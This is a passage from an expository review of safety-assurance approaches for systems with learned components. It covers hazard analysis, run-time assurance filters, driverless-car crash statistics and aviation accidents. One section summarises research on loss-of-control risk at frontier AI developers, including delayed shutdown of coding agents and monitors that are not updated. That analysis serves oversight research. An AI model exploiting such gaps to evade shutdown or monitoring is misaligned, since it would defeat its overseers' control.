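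That is a modest effort for a device that injects insulin, but fast-moving software teams may consider it too much. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites research in which STPA was potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lacked the necessary expertise. PHASE is partly meant to address this lack of expertise, with definitions and examples for people who have no training in safety engineering. Four graduate students tried an early draft, which is enough to find confusing passages but not to show that newcomers produce good analyses.

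The case studies have a similar weakness. They show that analysts can apply STPA to three very different kinds of model, and the sepsis example is convincing in itself. But Rismani and colleagues checked their results against the literature and with experts, not against a record of what went wrong in use. Neither medical system was in routine use. Rismani and colleagues also warn that the analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome, and that a diagram of commands and feedback is a poor way to show how colleagues reach a decision together.

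### STPA at frontier AI developers

A few researchers have applied STPA to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers must look for hazards systematically to be confident that they have not missed a significant risk. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to analyse a generic developer whose AI agents write the company's own code. They found four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model, for which public documents name no responsible person or team. Using STPA, they identified scenarios in which staff shut down an agent too late because a warning is delayed or approval is slow. Using another of the methods, which examines ordinary variation in how people work, they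 identified the risks that safeguards gradually loosen and that staff do not adjust monitors after switching to a new model.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so these are possible weaknesses rather than observed failures. They also note that the missing owners may exist without being named in public. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts prompts for finding causes of lost control in each part of the control loop. The framework does not address whether a model's goals match what people intend. It covers only a simple control loop in the operating phase and, like 29 of the 31 papers in the 2023 survey, leaves out development.

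## The third view: surround the learned component with verified checks

Hazard analysis can reveal missing training data or a badly designed reward, but it does not show that a finished network will brake for every pedestrian. Supporters of the third view accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and rely on simpler, verified parts to override its dangerous commands.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024; revised 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the fact that critical systems need failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing alone. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on understanding a design well enough to argue that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot understand neural networks this well, because developers arrive at the weights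 by experiment and cannot explain in detail how they work. They conclude that engineers should expect faults in the network and rely on other parts of the system to catch them.

### Two perspectives on trust

Bloomfield and Rushby call this view the dependability perspective. Its supporters trust the learned component as little as possible and base the safety argument on the parts that guard it. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance are close to the trustworthiness perspective.

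Most projects fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the network. For example, a safety argument for a car might rely partly on the network detecting 95% of stop signs. A pure dependability argument would have to hold even if the network detected none. Engineers have used similar methods for years with bought-in software whose development they could not inspect.

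In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers who respond to risks only by adjusting the model, for example by fine-tuning it. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the same poorly understood component is then both the source of the danger and the protection against it.

### Switching to a backup controller

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

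*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor overrides a controller when its command would break a safety limit. The F-16's controller was a person, but it could also be a neural network. The monitor needs data on the aircraft's state and often the proposed command, but not on how the controller chose that command, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time developers change the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

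The simplest version is a switch. The main controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that would follow. If a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because an accident can become unavoidable before the system breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

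Suppose the learned brake has such a monitor, with full braking as the backup, and the brakes act instantly. At 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. The network gives a new command every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 metres. If a lorry is 28 metres away and the network commands no braking, the car will be 26 metres away at the next check and still able to stop, so the monitor lets the command through. At 26 metres, the same command would bring the car to 24 metres, too close to stop in time, so the monitor switches to full braking and the car stops one metre short of the lorry.

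Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If this happens as soon as the car is safe again, the brakes may alternate rapidly between off and fully on. Designers can avoid this by keeping the backup in control until, for example, the car has stopped.

False alarms are another difficulty. While the F-16 system was being developed, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could succeed.

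### Filtering the command

A filter changes the network's command as little as safety allows, instead of replacing it. For the brake, let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle, *v* the car's speed and *a* the strongest deceleration available. The filter calculates

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

which is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The car can still stop in time as long as *h* is not negative. Apart from a scaling factor, Hobbs and colleagues use the same function for a car heading towards a wall.

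If the filter acted only when *h* reached zero, it would brake as abruptly as the switch. It therefore limits how fast *h* can shrink:

d*h*/d*t* + *h* ≥ 0

The rate constant here is 1 per second, so a car with 15 metres to spare may lose that margin no faster than 15 metres per second, and a car with 5 metres to spare no faster than 5 metres per second. Engineers call this a barrier condition because it lets *h* approach zero but not cross it.

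The condition translates directly into a braking command. If the car decelerates at *b*, the distance shrinks by *v* every second and the speed falls by *b*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Substituting this into the condition gives

*b* ≥ *a*(1 − *h*/*v*)

At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, the stopping distance is 25 metres and *h* is 15. The car must then brake at 8 × (1 − 15/20), or 2 m/s², or harder. If the network commands 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 2. If the network commands 3, the filter leaves the command alone. At the same speed but other distances, the minimum is:

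| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare (*h*) | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 15 m | 2 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | 6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

The minimum never exceeds 8 m/s² while *h* is zero or more, so the car can always comply. Designers have to prove this for every filter, since otherwise the system could reach a state where no available command satisfies the condition. They can adjust the rate constant. At 2 per second, the filter would start to act at 35 metres instead of 45 and would then have to increase the braking more sharply. A system with several controls, such as steering and brakes, needs more computation because at each step the filter searches for the command that is closest to the network's and meets every condition.

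An engineer can check all of this on paper, but can't do the same for the network. However, the proof applies only to the formula's model of the car, which leaves out the 0.2-second delay before the brakes take effect and assumes good grip. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. At 40 metres, a collision is already unavoidable, yet a filter set for 8 m/s² would require braking at only 2 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when a real system differs significantly from its model. Designers can allow for the worst plausible grip, but the filter will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

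### When the guard relies on learned perception

The filter also needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. Suppose the true distance is 25 metres, but the perception software reports 40. The filter calculates that the car has 15 metres to spare and requires braking of 2 m/s² when the car needs 8. If the error stays at 15 metres and the network never brakes harder than the filter requires, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Full braking from the start would just have stopped it in time. If the software fails to detect the obstacle, the filter requires no braking at all.

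The main weakness of the third view, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, is that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They distinguish systems whose guards use no machine learning from systems whose guards depend on it. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed area is in the first group because a conventional navigation system can establish where it is. The F-16 system also avoids the problem because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. A self-driving car is usually in the second group. Engineers can verify the software that checks its planned movements, but that software gets the positions of pedestrians and other cars from neural networks.

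A car can have a guard without learned perception, such as conventional radar connected to an emergency brake. But this guard may brake hard for a harmless object, and it protects against only some collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. The guards that engineers can verify may therefore be too crude to use alone, but more capable guards are hard to verify.

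### Diverse sensors, narrower domains and layered guards

One reply is to give the guard its own sensors or perception software. The guard's task can be simpler than the main system's. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but the guard could treat both as objects to avoid by a generous safety margin.

If two different perception systems each miss an obstacle in one case in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss it in one case in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence, and no strong reason to expect it. Some scenes are difficult for any system, such as a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. If the second system misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, both fail in one case in 100,000. That is ten times better than one system alone, but 1,000 times worse than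 if their errors were independent.

Two systems will also sometimes disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, false alarms increase. Combining their reports can introduce new errors, as it did before a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Another reply is to narrow the conditions in which the guard has to work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. In slow traffic, the guard could be forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed early. The car must also select the right guard reliably, which they expect to be fairly simple, perhaps without machine learning. Their expectation is plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, but less so for recognising fog.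 Designers can sometimes avoid the problem more directly by changing the system's purpose. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, for example, has far less need to recognise pedestrians.

The third reply is to use several layers of protection, as nuclear plants do. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the first two fail. Only the shutdown system needs very strong assurance. The limitation system is useful mainly because it makes disruptive shutdowns rarer.

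In a car, the middle layer could use its own learned perception. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer could detect the same obstruction earlier and change lanes. If it failed, the emergency brake would still be there as a backup.

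*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar sequence for spacecraft. Plan A is the main controller. Plan B is a filter or switch that intervenes briefly. Plan C is a backup that stays in control until some condition is met. Plan D is an emergency mode that prevents the loss of the spacecraft.

Layering is the strongest of the three replies, because modest evidence is enough for the middle layer. It still needs a last layer that recognises every serious hazard without relying on the network, and nobody has shown that such a layer exists for city driving. Layers can also conflict. If the main system plans a safe manoeuvre that passes close to another car, the emergency brake may interrupt it, so developers have to design the layers together.

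### A neural-network wingman under a filter

A guard is also a controller, so its own commands can be dangerous. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) examined this problem at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. They applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test to find requirements before anyone built the system.

In the planned test, a network trained by trial and error flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A filter keeps the wingman at least a minimum distance from the lead and inside permitted airspace. The wingman represents an unmanned aircraft but carries a safety pilot who can take over at any time.

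The control structure has two levels. The upper level contains the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft. The lower level shows the inside of the wingman:

| Controller | What it does |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Sends the pitch, roll, speed and yaw it wants to the filter |
| Filter | Passes on that command, or the closest safe one |
| Envelope monitor | Hands control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as airspeed, or if the pilot asks for control |
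| Safety pilot | Watches the flight, takes over if necessary, and can switch the filter off or adjust it |
| Control selector | Sends either the filter's or the pilot's command to the aircraft |

The team defined six hazards. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre violently enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. It could also fail to store the test data or to carry out the planned test. The team then looked for unsafe control actions by every part, including the filter. These are some of the ways in which the filter could cause or fail to prevent a hazard:

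| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A position report from either aircraft is wrong | Compare inputs with earlier values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are implausible |
| The network stops sending commands | Use its last command in the calculation |
| An operator enters the wrong separation distance or airspace boundary | Make the units obvious and check the values |
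| The filter sends a speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
| The calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time available for each step |
| Someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead | Check the distance first and warn the crew |
| No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |

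None of these scenarios requires a mistake in the filter's mathematics. Proving the barrier condition would not reveal the mix-up between feet per second and knots, which could make the aircraft fly almost 70% faster than the filter commanded. The analysis also led the team to add signals to the design, including one that shows the crew whose command the selector is using. The second and third views can work together in this way, with STPA finding what could go wrong with a guard that engineers have otherwise verified.

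However, the results depend heavily on the safety pilot. Seven of the filter's 16 requirements involve alerting or relying on the pilot or test engineer. The pilot can also check the position reports by looking out of the window, which gives the aircraft a second, independent source of perception. An operational unmanned wingman would have neither safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues say the requirements are at an early research stage. The design also avoids much of the perception problem because the lead aircraft, unlike a pedestrian, transmits its own position.

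Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how this kind of design could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they studied, they found two criteria that a complex network could not easily satisfy directly, so they based an assurance argument on the filter instead. One of these criteria calls for developers to evaluate software to eliminate hazardous events, and for it the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. The wingman's filter, for example, has no information about the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the safety pilot has to watch for it.

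A verified guard is therefore only as good as the constraints that engineers give it. This is a serious limitation. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft accidents caused by system failures to poor safety requirements, rather than to errors in checking that the software met them.

### How driverless-car developers differ in 2026

Developers of driverless cars disagree about how many checks to put around a learned driving system. Their public statements are partly marketing but also reflect real differences in design.

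The British company Wayve favours end-to-end driving, in which one learned system converts sensor data into driving decisions. In City AM's *Wayve*, a company representative contrasts this single "driving intelligence" with older systems built on hand-coded "if this, then that" rules. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives an economic reason in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He wants to spread the cost of one large model over many applications instead of building a separate network for each. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Kendall came to see rule-based driving as expensive and inflexible during his doctorate.

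An end-to-end driving system can still have separate checks. Wayve's February 2026 funding announcement refers to a "safety-by-design architecture". But the company also promotes its cars' ability to drive without detailed maps or a fixed service area. This makes the second of the three replies harder to use, because that reply depends on narrowing the conditions a guard must handle.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, rejects what it calls pure end-to-end driving. Waymo (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions, and calls its own independent validation layer, which monitors every path the main driving system proposes, "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that even the best AI models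 still hallucinate. Waymo had already insisted in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) that developers cannot add safety as an afterthought.

Volkswagen is developing robotaxis with Mobileye software that combines learned driving with a separate rule-based system. In Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*, Christian Senger, who heads Volkswagen's autonomous driving business, predicts that European regulators will not accept end-to-end AI because nobody can prove how it works. Senger has a commercial interest in this prediction, since his competitors Wayve and Tesla use end-to-end AI.

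Of these designs, Volkswagen's appears closest to the dependability perspective, because engineers can read and verify its rules. How much protection the rules provide depends on whether they use the same perception software as the learned driver. Waymo's position is less clear-cut than its criticism of end-to-end driving suggests, because its validation layer is also based on AI. A separate learned check can catch the main system's errors, but engineers cannot verify it on paper as they can the braking filter. Waymo therefore has to support its check largely with evidence from tests and road use.

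## The fourth view: show safety by statistics

Supporters of the fourth view treat injury counts as the most important evidence of safety. Anyone can count how often Waymo's cars hurt people, although engineers cannot verify the cars' learned validation layer by analysis. They argue that a learned system prevents accidents if it drives enough miles and injures fewer people than the human drivers or written rules it replaces, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

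This view has a strong case because the other three depend on someone foreseeing the hazards. A crash count includes crashes involving a child on a scooter, slush on the radar or a stop sign reflected in a shop window, whether or not anyone had listed these as hazards. The difficulty is deciding how many miles of driving are enough to show safety.

### How much clean driving a claim needs

Suppose each trial of a system fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, since at any higher rate, *n* trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the left side is close to −*np*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

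Twenty clean runs, like those of Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone in light wind, leave a possible failure rate of 14% (the shortcut gives 15%). Chae and colleagues' brake hit nobody in 10,000 simulated trials at 1.5 seconds, so its bound there is 0.03%. Stricter claims need far more:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Exposure needed without a single event |
|---|---|
| Fails in under 1% of runs | 300 runs |
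| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most a hundredth of that death rate | 27.5 billion miles |
| At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The second row is the best-known result of *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their reliability. The US death rate at the time was 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, and would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which changes these distances only slightly.

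The three billion hours in the last row are out of reach, because 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years to complete them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that even modest claims require testers to draw tests at random from real operating conditions, judge every result correctly and show that the future will resemble the past.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the largest set of driverless mileage and crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that US regulators require. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

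| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals can be calculated from the counts by assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human benchmark rate is exact. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for error in the benchmark.

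The improvement varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

The newest peer-reviewed study in this series, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study again found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo employees have co-written much of this research, as Gizmodo points out, so an outside check is valuable.

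Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Some of the more detailed results rest on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

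The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which may affect the results. Jang had a language model read such descriptions, and it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other party, according to the recorded contact points. Human readers may do better, but the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often still calls for caution, and it is based on two crashes. Jang used the contact points instead and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars across all companies struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This supports the direction of the IIHS finding.

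### Which human drivers to compare with

The choice of benchmark can greatly change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. The resulting rates for human drivers are 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' IIHS data and 6.71 in Waymo's.

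Waymo raises its benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but this explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Waymo's weighting is the better match in principle, because dense streets are more dangerous for everyone. But Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below even the lower IIHS benchmark, although this was based on five crashes.

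The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

Empty cars are a more serious complication because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang found that 66% of crashes in the human data involved an injury, compared with 28% of driverless crashes overall and 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. But airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of its advantage.

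There is also a dispute about which drivers should set the standard. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a system "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from driving as it is now. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. In New York, a 2026 report compared Waymo with for-hire vehicles and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) rejects that conclusion. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover both crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

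A large difference in injury crashes remains after each of these adjustments, so the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them on city streets in these areas is strong. This evidence does not cover freeways, snow or other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts the result "on a limited scale" but considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

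### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. According to the article, there is no clear sign that the Waymo contributed to either death.

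The article responds to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), in which David Zipper says that nobody knows yet. According to The Argument, Zipper counted deaths per mile for human drivers but involvements in fatal crashes per mile for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles but one involvement in a fatal crash per 100,000 miles.

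By the second measure, a human-driven car is in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so human-driven cars would be in about 2.3 such crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in two, which is no evidence that they are safer or less safe. With two events, the 95% bound rises from 3/*n* to 6.3/*n*. Even with no more fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 350 million miles in total to show a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

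### Getting more from fewer miles

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to count injuries instead of deaths, but this assumes that deaths fall when injuries do, which may not be true. A car could avoid nearly every ordinary collision but, once in 50 million miles, fail to detect a stationary lorry and kill its passenger. Its injury record would look excellent, yet it would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do.

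Near misses are more common still, and Dietterich recommends counting them because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. A car's sensors can record each time the car comes within, say, two metres of a pedestrian. But if a pedestrian jumps clear and stays more than two metres away, the car records no near miss. To catch such cases, developers would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

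Simulation lets developers repeat a rare danger as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results depend on the simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones. Human crashes also leave out any mistake that only a machine would make.

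Developers can go further by sampling dangerous scenarios deliberately and weighting the results by how often each scenario occurs:

crashes per mile = sum over scenarios of (encounters per mile × probability of a crash per encounter)

For instance, a car using Chae and colleagues' braking system crashed in 18.85% of trials when a pedestrian stepped out 1.1 seconds ahead. If a pedestrian did this once every 100,000 miles, the car would have about 1.9 such crashes per million miles. Testing 10,000 of these encounters on the road would take a billion miles of driving, whereas a simulator can produce them directly.

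The saving depends on knowing the frequencies. If pedestrians step out that late once every 10,000 miles, the true contribution is ten times the estimate. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, so this method lacks the main advantage of counting real crashes.

### Hidden hazards, new software and late evidence

A good average can hide a specific defect. If a fault added one serious-injury crash every 100 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes would roughly double but still be about 90% below the human rate. Regulators would want the fault corrected anyway, as they did when Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses.

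Supporters can reply that statisticians can divide crash data by type, as Waymo does, and that the results become more informative as mileage grows. The IIHS study was inconclusive about whether Waymo was better or worse with cyclists, while Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. But someone has to choose the categories, and each division leaves fewer crashes in each category. A hazard analysis is a good source of categories that standard crash statistics omit.

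The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools its releases, arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, judging by the total of more than 220 million that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. At the human rate, there would be about 11 serious-injury crashes over that distance. At Waymo's past rate, a fleet driving that far each quarter would have about one every six months. If one release had driven all those miles, the company could have noticed within the quarter that its crash rate had risen to the human level, but probably not that it had doubled.

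Crash statistics also become available only after the public has taken the risk. One argument in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* is that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying the patients would have died of cancer anyway. Waymo counters with a RAND model in which releasing a slightly better system early prevents more harm than waiting for a much better one. That is a good reason to accept imperfect cars only if they are already better than human drivers on the first day, when there are no crash statistics to show it. Waymo has the best statistics of any company, but it still decides on each release using tests and a safety case, and uses its crash record to check those decisions afterwards.

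### How written rules got round the arithmetic

The same 3/*n* limit applies to rule-based systems. Aircraft makers examined the design of their control software, traced each requirement to the code and sometimes proved properties of the code. They then checked what remained uncertain with a feasible amount of testing, rather than flying the software for three billion hours before selling it. For the braking rule, testers mainly have to confirm the assumptions behind one formula, instead of sampling every possible approach to a lorry.

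Bloomfield and Rushby explain how such prior evidence reduces the testing needed. Without other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. A manufacturer with that confidence can introduce the system in stages. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing without failure may be enough to begin, and the first year's record then supports operation in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, provided that risk is tolerable from the start.

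The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this staged approach when it rests on testing and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the approach needs justified confidence beforehand, and they doubt that engineers can have this in a neural network. The discount is therefore smallest for neural networks, although they need it most. A verified guard can restore part of the discount, so that testing only has to cover the hazards that the guard does not control.

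## Do accidents come from failed components or from inadequate control?

The four views require different evidence partly because they differ on why accidents happen. An engineer who expects accidents to start with a failing part will mainly try to make each part, including the neural network, more dependable. Leveson expects most accidents to come from controls that do not enforce the right constraint, in which case better parts help less. The two explanations overlap, because she counts broken parts among the causes of inadequate control. A fair test therefore has to ask whether the accident would still have happened if every part had met its specification.

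Five well-known cases give some answers. Two involve only rules that engineers wrote, and three involve self-driving cars with learned components.

### Warsaw, 1993: braking logic that worked as specified

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Written rules determined when each of the aircraft's three means of slowing down could start, as Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) explains:

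- **Spoilers**, panels on the wings that destroy lift, needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear leg or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
- **Reverse thrust** needed the load on both legs.
- **Wheel brakes** needed the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a reference speed.

The rules made sense because these devices are dangerous in the air. Two years earlier, a thrust reverser had deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

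The tower at Warsaw had warned of wind shear, so the crew flew faster than usual. The tower had also reported a partial headwind, but a storm front was passing and the aircraft had a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot tried to brake as soon as the right wheels touched down, but the brakes did not respond. The spoilers and reverse thrust started when the left wheels touched down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that.

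No part of the braking system broke, but its process model was wrong because the software still registered the aircraft as flying. The crew was also mistaken about the wind. Soon after the crash, The Independent reported that investigators had found a previously unknown problem in the braking design, which many other airliners shared.

It is tempting to stop there and blame the logic. Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer, tested this by modelling the landing and changing one condition at a time. The results in Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, show how far the aircraft would have travelled from the start of the runway, which had 2,830 metres available by this measure:

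| Change | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Spoilers and reverse thrust start with one main wheel and the nosewheel down | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning, so the brakes also start on time | About 2,350 m |
| Air and ground speed within Lufthansa's limits, so the delay also disappears | 2,225 m |

Any of the three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, and better logic would have done so by the smallest margin. Leyman concludes that it is not worth trying to isolate one cause. The crew also had an imperfect description of the brakes. Ladkin found ambiguities and gaps in the operating manual's account when translating it into formal logic in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*.

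### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: a false reading and a repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest of the five cases for the view that accidents start with broken parts. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air read far too high. A rule-based function called MCAS then tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and it could activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

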